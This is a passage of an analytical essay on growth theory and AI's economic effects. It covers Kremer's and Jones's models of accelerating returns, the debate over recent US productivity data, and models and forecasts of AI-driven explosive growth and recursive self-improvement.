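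Progress can accelerate even when φ is below 1 if population grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. If land's share of income is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people, who produce 3 per cent more ideas if λ is 1. When φ is 0, keeping technology's growth rate constant takes only 1 per cent more researchers, so growth accelerates. When φ is −2, it takes 3 per cent more, so growth stays constant.

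Kremer considers it possible that land's share is only a tenth once the model includes capital. The same improvement would then support 10 per cent more people, and growth would accelerate even at a φ of −2.

Kremer combines the historical pattern with modern growth rates and gets a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. His φ is much higher than Jones's −2, largely because he uses population growth of 1 per cent a year for n, and the number of researchers has grown much faster.

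Technology could in principle have accelerated without population growth, but only if φ were about 4. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so with that φ its growth rate should have risen eightfold, and it did not rise by anything close to that much.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Technology eventually improved too quickly for population to keep up, so income per person rose. At first, higher incomes meant more surviving children. Later, parents had fewer children, and Kremer cites several possible reasons, including the rising value of women's time and greater investment in education. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) also models how living standards barely changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply in less than two centuries.

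Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when more output stopped leading to more people in the leading economies. Their income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, without accelerating. The number of researchers kept rising, which offset the growing difficulty of research but did not restore the loop.

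The annual growth rate of world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to these data, and it reaches infinity by 2047. Like the engineers' date of 2026, this extrapolation assumes that the old feedback continues.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Most of Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2023) that statistical results based on this atlas are unreliable. He considers the pre-1500 figures for most countries little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy.

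Kremer anticipated some of this criticism and argues that random errors would hide the pattern. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He adds that McEvedy and Jones thought population levelled off between major inventions, which his model does not predict. But errors that come from the compilers' beliefs about the economy are not random, so his first argument does little to address them. Three other sets of estimates give similar results, though their compilers may have relied on some of the same guesses.

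The acceleration is much more certain than the exact rule. Even if the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of five in either direction, average growth between then and AD 1 would still be only 0.02 to 0.05 per cent a year, far below twentieth-century rates. The data cannot show whether growth rose smoothly with population or jumped after a few events, such as the invention of farming.

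### Is there still a law of acceleration?

Falling research productivity is compatible with steady exponential growth and even with acceleration, so it does not by itself refute either thesis. But it counts against Kurzweil's mechanism, because when φ is below 1, the feedback from existing knowledge is too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own.

Growth has not accelerated since the middle of the twentieth century, which contradicts the version of the broad thesis that predicts rising growth rates. In the equation, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, each additional percentage point of sustained technological growth requires research effort to grow three percentage points faster. For technology's growth rate to double every decade from 1 per cent, the growth of research effort would have to rise from 3 per cent a year to at least 6 and then 12, but in rich countries it has been slowing.

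The constant form of the broad thesis could hold in the future only if research effort keeps growing exponentially. If all researchers are human, this eventually requires endless population growth.

Defenders of accelerating returns can point to the longer record. The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* notes that if rising difficulty were all that mattered, hunter-gatherers would have made the fastest progress. It concludes that people generally get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, and that this will continue. The point about hunter-gatherers is right, but the conclusion overlooks Kremer's explanation that much of the past improvement came from population growth, and that richer societies stopped turning their extra output into more children.

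The best remaining defence of accelerating returns is that acceleration could return if something other than births turned output into research. Davidson thinks machines might do this, and considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. This is a conditional claim rather than a law, and its defenders have to show that research effort from the new source would grow faster than ideas become harder to find.

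## Whether AI has raised measured productivity so far

AI systems have improved much faster than productivity has grown in the economies that use them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months, a period in which American output per hour would rise by about 6 per cent at its average growth rate since 2022. A Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues also cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year.

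The time horizon has weaknesses as a guide to economic value. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, and it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks come from software engineering and machine learning. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add that the horizon measures what is technically feasible, while a firm also has to pay for the computing and fit the model into its systems. A model that fails half the time also needs someone to check its work. Nobody knows how much more a model is worth to a firm when its horizon doubles, so a 61-fold rise does not imply any particular gain in output.

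### The official figures

Every quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes output per hour for American business outside farming. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported the preliminary figures for the third quarter of 2026 and the averages for the current and previous business cycles. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025 as they stood in March 2026.

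| Period | Growth in output per hour (%) |
|---|---|
| 2007–19, average per year | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026, average per year | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 3.6 |

The last figure corresponds to a rise in output per hour of only about 0.9 per cent in three months. Growth was 2.1 per cent at an annual rate in the second quarter and also 2.1 per cent over the whole year, so the two quarters before the second must have averaged less than 1.5 per cent.

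Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, but more slowly than in 2000–07, when it grew 2.7 per cent a year. Growth has not sped up as AI has spread. It was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or the latest four quarters, when AI models were far better and more firms were using them.

Revisions can also change the size of the pickup. In March 2026, BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. This revision and a good fourth quarter raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, which increased the improvement on 2007–19 from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. In November the agency raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, this time because it had revised output upward.

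Total factor productivity (TFP) has picked up less than output per hour. The official TFP series grew by 1.0 per cent a year in 2019–25, compared with 0.6 per cent in 2007–19, which accounts for a little over half of the pickup in output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP series rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. On these figures, nearly all of that year's gain came from additional capital, changes in skill and more intensive use of existing capacity. The adjusted series is noisy, and one year of it cannot rule out a modest contribution from AI, but it does not support the idea of a technology boom.

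### Brynjolfsson's harvest

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who has a bet with Gordon on this question, believes that a lasting rise in productivity growth has begun. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises his argument from the Financial Times. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of American job growth by about 403,000, while output was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent. Because fewer workers than expected had produced that output, productivity was higher, and he put its growth at about 2.7 per cent for 2025. He thinks firms spent the early years of AI reorganising, which is the dip in the productivity J-curve, and are now entering a "harvest phase".

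He was right that the earlier figures had overstated hours, as the March revision confirmed, but the first official figure for 2025 was 2.2 per cent. He accepts that the data are noisy and that a trend takes several quarters to confirm. The Decoder points out that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

The Decoder's main objection is that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, may have produced the growth in output. This objection is stronger against claims about GDP than against claims about productivity, because building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output. Output per hour rises only if those hours are unusually productive or if the extra demand keeps existing workers busier. Much of the equipment is also imported, and Soto and colleagues found that imports of computers and parts offset much of the investment's contribution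 to GDP growth in quarters when those imports rose sharply.

A greater difficulty for Brynjolfsson is that few firms seem to have done the reorganising that a harvest requires. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on an analysis by the San Francisco Fed, says that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but in less than 6 per cent of all working hours. The analysis found few signs of the thorough reorganisation that earlier technologies needed. If firms are still at the start of the J-curve, AI could yet raise productivity, but it is unlikely to explain growth that has already happened.

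### Luck's hoarded labour

Philip Luck, director of the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, attributes the pickup to the labour market. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. They have since worked off the surplus, mostly by hiring less.

If a firm has four more workers than the 100 it needs, and those four leave without reducing output, output per worker rises by 4 per cent. This is a one-time gain that requires no new technology. Luck calculates that productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 and 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. A surplus of about 4 per cent of workers across the economy could account for the extra 1.1 percentage points a year for three or four years, after which growth should fall back.

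His evidence comes from comparing industries. He tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude model. None predicted which industries would cut hours after 2022 or which would have faster productivity growth up to 2024. An industry's surplus labour in 2021 did predict the cuts in hours, even when he controlled for each AI measure.

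This is good evidence that AI did not cause the slowdown in hours. It explains productivity less completely, because Luck reports the hoarding result only for hours, and an industry that cuts hours because its sales are falling may not become more productive. Also, if the measure of surplus labour relies on the level of hours in 2021, any industry whose hours were overestimated that year would seem to have hoarded labour and then shed it.

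The detailed industry data end in 2024, before most of the recent growth in adoption. Luck accepts that AI may have affected individual firms in ways that don't show up in these data, but he rules out an effect large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by then.

Luck also compares the present with the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2000, American output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3 per cent, and productivity rose with it. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace, while annual growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. That resembles the recovery from the 2009 recession, when firms produced more without rehiring. Capital growth has also slowed, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology unless the statistics omit much intangible capital.

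That exception matters because the J-curve assumes missing intangible capital. The comparison with the 1990s is not decisive either. A technology that replaces labour could leave output unchanged and reduce hours, particularly if firms were reluctant to expand for other reasons. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, the Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes suggests that tariff uncertainty made American companies hesitate to hire, which would raise measured productivity without AI or hoarding. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours grew by 0.1 per cent. Strong output growth is closer to the pattern of the 1990s, though one quarter is weak evidence.

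Carollo and colleagues think that most of the pickup predates generative AI and that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far, though they think its effects will probably be large and persistent eventually. Keynes reports that the economist Jonathan Haskel dates the technological turning point to 2017, when researchers published the design on which today's language models are based. If he is right, AI could have contributed to a pickup that started before ChatGPT. But a design raises output only when firms use it, and even in late 2025 fewer than a fifth of American businesses in the Census Bureau's survey reported using AI.

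The government's finances depend on who is right. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included an allowance for AI's effect on productivity in its official budget forecasts for the first time. Luck estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected if the labour-driven part of the pickup reversed completely.

### Industries that use AI most

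If AI were raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be pulling ahead. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in the least exposed, which includes construction, utilities and hotels. But the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly consistent over time, and the most exposed group was already ahead before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot be the cause of its lead.

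In a study Keynes describes, economists writing for the St. Louis Fed deal with this problem by comparing each industry with its own past. They asked workers how much time AI saved them, then measured how far each industry's productivity growth between the launch of ChatGPT and mid-2025 exceeded its 2015–19 trend. Productivity growth had increased most in the industries where workers reported saving the most time. The relationship became slightly stronger with another quarter of data.

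This seems to contradict Luck, who found no link between AI exposure and faster productivity growth. The difference could arise because Luck's industry data stop in 2024 and the study uses exposure to AI rather than time saved. The St. Louis result could also reflect innovative industries adopting AI early and improving quickly for other reasons. Comparing an industry with its own past accounts for a steady lead over other industries, but not for a recent improvement that happened to coincide with AI. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save, and Keynes notes that they may not use that time to produce anything.

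More recent data strengthen the case that AI has raised productivity in at least one industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software companies, so part of this growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that develop AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. When a company's sales multiply while its staff grows slowly, the sector's output per hour rises even if nobody else in the sector works differently.

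Even a surge in productivity adds little to total growth if it is confined to one small part of the economy, and quarterly figures are too noisy to reveal a small change within a few years.

### From faster tasks to more output

In controlled experiments, AI consistently helps people complete particular tasks faster, according to Soto and colleagues. Several things can reduce this gain before it reaches national output.

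The simplest explanation is that most work still doesn't involve AI. If people use it in 6 per cent of working hours and produce 25 per cent more in those hours, total output per hour rises by 1.5 per cent. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to late 2025, this adds 0.5 percentage points a year, and a benefit half as large would add 0.25. The San Francisco Fed analysis that Realtid describes gives the same range for AI's contribution to productivity growth so far. If that range is correct, AI explains between about a quarter and a half of Luck's 1.1-point pickup.

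That range is probably too high. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some data assume people put all the time they save to productive use. Even a gain of 0.25 points is also hard to reconcile with a year in which utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 per cent, unless other sources of efficiency were getting worse.

Software development shows how a gain shrinks on the way to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but raised the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. A release also needs design, testing and review, and these become bottlenecks when coding speeds up. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other steps did not change, a 30 per cent increase in releases would imply that coding had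 been about 36 per cent of the work:

1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3

Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent (1/0.64). This calculation is illustrative, because some of the extra coding activity may reflect longer programs or more changes to the same program. The study found no corresponding increase in downloads. If users did not want the additional releases, the economic gain was smaller than 30 per cent and demand was the remaining bottleneck.

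Errors in price indices can hide gains too. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and cuts its fees, its measured output may fall unless the price index reflects the lower fees. Such errors could hide part of AI's effect in the industries that use it most, but nobody has shown that they have grown recently.

Companies report larger benefits than appear in the national figures. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Keynes cites a Goldman Sachs compilation of corporate claims in which the average boost was 32 per cent, and compares such claims to parents boasting in a playground. Her scepticism is justified, because if a fifth of the economy had become 32 per cent more productive within three years, that alone would have raised total output per hour by about 6 per cent, leaving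 little of the growth since 2022 to other causes. The claims must therefore come from unusually successful firms, or describe single tasks rather than whole businesses.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, particularly in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Most of the benefit seemed to come from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, which fits poorly with the idea that AI explains why firms need fewer hours.

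Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely between surveys. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69 per cent of businesses were using AI. The Census Bureau's figure at about the same time was below 20 per cent. Differences in the questions and the mix of firms probably explain much of the gap, since the bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks and larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. Neither figure measures how much work a firm does with AI, which matters more for productivity.

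### Which data would decide

Further years of data will test the hoarding explanation. Each additional year of productivity growth at 2.4 per cent, instead of 1.3, would require firms to have carried a surplus of roughly another 1 per cent of their workforce in 2021. Once that surplus is gone, firms can expand output only by hiring or by becoming more efficient. If hours start growing normally again and productivity growth falls back below 1.5 per cent, Luck will have been right. If hiring recovers and productivity still grows by more than 2 per cent a year, hoarding cannot be the explanation, though AI would not necessarily be the right one.

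Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 could separate the two causes more directly. If Brynjolfsson is right, productivity should now be growing faster than before in industries that use AI heavily but had little surplus labour in 2021. If Luck is right, industries that had a large surplus but use little AI should have had the larger gains, and those gains should be ending. Soto and colleagues would likewise treat a widening gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, and evidence that AI investment raises productivity, as possible signs of broader change.

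Labour's share of output is less useful for this purpose. It fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could lower the share, but so would anything else that makes pay grow more slowly than the value of what workers produce.

The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series would be more informative over several years than over four quarters. Harder work and fuller use of machines cannot raise output indefinitely, so a lasting improvement in technology should eventually raise adjusted TFP as well. If adjusted TFP kept growing by 1 per cent or more a year, the growth would be hard to attribute to the business cycle. If growth stayed near zero for several more years, AI would not have raised measured efficiency, even if the models could complete very long tasks.

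## Whether AI could reverse the decline in research productivity

AI has done little so far to raise measured productivity, but its largest effect might come through research. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on the number of human researchers, and therefore on birth rates. If computers could do the research, a richer economy could buy more of them, restoring the feedback loop that ended when birth rates fell. Davidson describes how more ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

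Growth could accelerate in this way even while research productivity kept falling, because a machine that does a researcher's work counts as an effective researcher. Growth depends on whether the number of machine researchers grows faster than discoveries become harder to make.

### Machine researchers in the idea production function

The idea production function sets new ideas per year equal to θ × S^λ × A^φ, where S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. Suppose S grows in proportion to A, because better technology lets the same budget run proportionally more machine researchers. Replacing S with c × A, where c is a constant, and dividing by A gives:

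growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is above 1, the last exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows. The table shows one case of each kind, with λ at 1 and growth starting at 1 per cent a year.

| Level of technology | Growth rate, φ = 0.5 | Years to get there | Growth rate, φ = −2 | Years to get there |
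|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 59 | 0.25% | 150 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100 | 0.06% | 750 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 129 | 0.02% | 3,150 |

With φ at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after 200 years. By year 100 the growth rate has doubled but the number of researchers has quadrupled, so research productivity has halved. With φ at −2, growth still slows, although machines shorten the first doubling to 150 years, from the 233 that a constant number of researchers would need.

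Jones estimates φ at 0.8 for transistor density, which implies that progress would accelerate, and at −2 for the American economy, which implies that it would fade. Machine researchers could therefore set off runaway improvement in one technology without doing so in technology generally.

### When machines also do the production

An economy whose machines can replace workers has a second loop, because it can use its output to build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, combine the two loops. They write output as A × K^β, where K is the stock of capital, including the machines that replace workers. Rewritten to match the φ used above, their condition for accelerating growth is:

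λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the economy puts 1 per cent more into both research and capital. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the extra research eventually improves technology by a third of 1 per cent. The extra capital raises output by β per cent. If β is 0.7, the two gains add up to 1.03 per cent, more than the original increase, so growth accelerates. If β is 0.6, they add up to 0.93 per cent and growth fades.

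Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the first term from Bloom and colleagues, so β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to explode. In today's economy β is only about 0.3, because most machines are of little use without workers. If machines could do all the work, doubling them might double output, which would make β equal to 1. Scarce land, energy or minerals would lower it. Growth can therefore explode even if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues say, provided that machines replace people in production as well as in research.

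Their second argument needs no new technology. They estimate that the computing needed to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per digital worker. If such a worker were as productive as the average American, adding more of them would be enough to make an economy that saved a fifth of its output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. The cost estimate is the weakest part of this argument, because it assumes software as efficient as the brain.

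Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and find none of them decisive. Regulation could prevent such growth, but they think it would need lasting coordination between countries with strong reasons to defect. They criticize people who expect land or energy to run short for rarely calculating how much growth the shortage would still allow. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They also warn that the models have never been tested under such conditions.

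In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu argues that acceleration on this scale is close to a historical norm, since farming and industry each brought much faster growth. He also mentions countries that have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up, but they are a weak precedent because they were adopting technology that others had already invented. His opponent warns that a model's simplifications may be harmless in the economy it was built for but not in others.

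### Tasks that still need people

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what happens when machines gradually take over research. New Things Under the Sun illustrates their results with an example in which each step forward takes twice as much work as the last. If robots do all the inventing and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year. If each step less than doubled the number of robots, progress would slow.

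The result is very different if people still do part of the work and every task is essential. Suppose that machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and that the number of human inventors grows by 0.7 per cent a year. Inventors whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones, so the labour available for each remaining task grows by 3 per cent a year and doubles in 23 years. Each step then takes 23 years instead of 100, but progress is no faster after a century, when machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, than when they did 1 per cent.

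In this model, growth depends on how quickly machines take over further tasks, not on the share they already do, unless that share reaches 100 per cent. This fits the computer age, when machines took over one research task after another while growth stayed flat or slowed.

The conclusion depends on whether the human tasks are essential. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the example of research that consists of summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. An AI that summarises papers instantly would not make the laboratory work any faster. But if better analysis let scientists reach the same discovery with far fewer experiments, the laboratory work would hold them back much less.

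Economists' estimates vary widely with this assumption. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19 per cent in total. The bottleneck formula gives that figure when the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, but output would double if it were 0.5. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, by contrast, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks.

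Rapid automation can also overcome the bottlenecks for a time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Better software helps other fields of research, and higher output pays for more research, so the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, so the dispute becomes one about how fast automation will advance.

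### AI's record in research

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 41.3 million papers in which researchers doing AI-assisted work published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5 per cent as AI use spread, because AI-assisted work moved towards fields with plenty of data. Some of the difference in output probably reflects who adopts AI, since productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools.

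Castellacci and colleagues describe the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs as ambiguous or negative, but part of that evidence is too old to show the effects of generative AI. For disruption, they rely on the 2023 study by Park and colleagues, whose data end in 2010.

The most striking figures come from AI companies studying their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company used AI, not how much it gained from it.

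Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. It judged the model's choice better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

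Tests of what AI can do by itself are less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research. It found weaknesses in both "taste" (judging what is worth pursuing) and carrying out the work, though four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. In the AI companies' own tests, their models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

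According to Castellacci and colleagues, one paper written entirely by AI received review scores high enough for acceptance at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. Reviewers can judge whether a paper looks sound and original, but they cannot yet know whether anyone will build on it.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links:

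return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The estimate for the first link is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given standard) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an equivalent figure of 0.32 for the whole economy, which makes AI software a much more promising place for a loop to start.

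The third link has a strength of about 6.5. Capability here is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to that score. The condition is therefore met if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff were right in reporting a fourfold gain, each point would have added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

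The result is sensitive to uncertain figures. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth, would raise the threshold to 18 per cent. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the last four points alone had doubled researchers' productivity, the latest return would be above 17 per cent a point.

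METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, is similarly cautious. It calls the calibration a very loose first draft and does not rule out a substantial acceleration. The speed of AI progress does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, to show that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop.

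Even if such a loop started, it could later stop. Some algorithms are near their limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed. Some algorithms may help only when companies also have more computing power, and supplying it takes money, electricity and local consent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

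They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Software and mathematics are easy to check automatically, so models can train on them without waiting for people to grade the results. An AI might become superb at improving algorithms but progress slowly at work whose quality takes months to judge. The economy would then gain much less than the AI's benchmark scores would lead people to expect.

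### The forecasts

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on productivity. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with two later forecasts that use similar formulas. All three multiply the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks that firms will find worthwhile to automate, the cost saving on each task and labour's share of output.

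| Forecast | Tasks affected | Worth automating | Cost saving | Labour's share | TFP gain, total | TFP gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and others, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and others, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
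| Korinek and others, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and their co-authors express the cost saving as a logarithm, so their figure of 0.80 means a cut of about 55 per cent. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their forecast is ten times his.

Acemoglu's inputs reflect what AI could do in the early 2020s, so his figure is now best read as a record of what a leading economist expected then. Castellacci and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of his work, still give the figure as 0.66 per cent. His formula adds up savings on existing tasks and leaves out AI's effect on research, so it could not produce accelerating growth whatever the inputs.

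Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, expects AI to raise productivity by less than computers did around 2000, when output per hour briefly grew by about 3 per cent a year. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he attributes this to a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can make plausible errors, so an expert has to check its work. If AI instantly drafts a contract that would take a lawyer four hours to write, but checking the draft takes three hours, the lawyer saves only one hour.

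The same problem appears in research. An audit reported by Castellacci and colleagues found one invented reference for every 277 medical papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. However, Frey's clearest example of wasted time comes from a trial of early 2025 AI tools, in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI. The amount of checking people must do also varies by field. It is close to zero for a mathematical proof that a program can check, but could stay high for a legal opinion because somebody has to take responsibility for it.

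In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept the technologists' view of AI's abilities but reject their view of growth. They consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for rich economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

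Their argument starts from levels. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would make a country twice as rich in 15 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 per cent a year, which over the same period would make it four to eight times as rich. Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce such growth once capital replaces labour, because extra machines no longer have to wait for workers to operate them. But they think it requires several conditions to hold together:

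- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever has become automated.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

They also point out that Anthropic's own economic model, by Korinek and his co-authors, reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. The two economists have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14 per cent, so the bet tests a much weaker claim than the one they argue for.

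Most other forecasters are closer to Moll and Imas than to Amodei. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, describes a 2026 survey that asked economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the public to assume rapid AI progress by 2030. Only the people from the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year. Official forecasts are lower still. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project less than 2 per cent a year for the coming decade, according to *AI's phony war?* from Faster, Please!.

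### The premise that divides them

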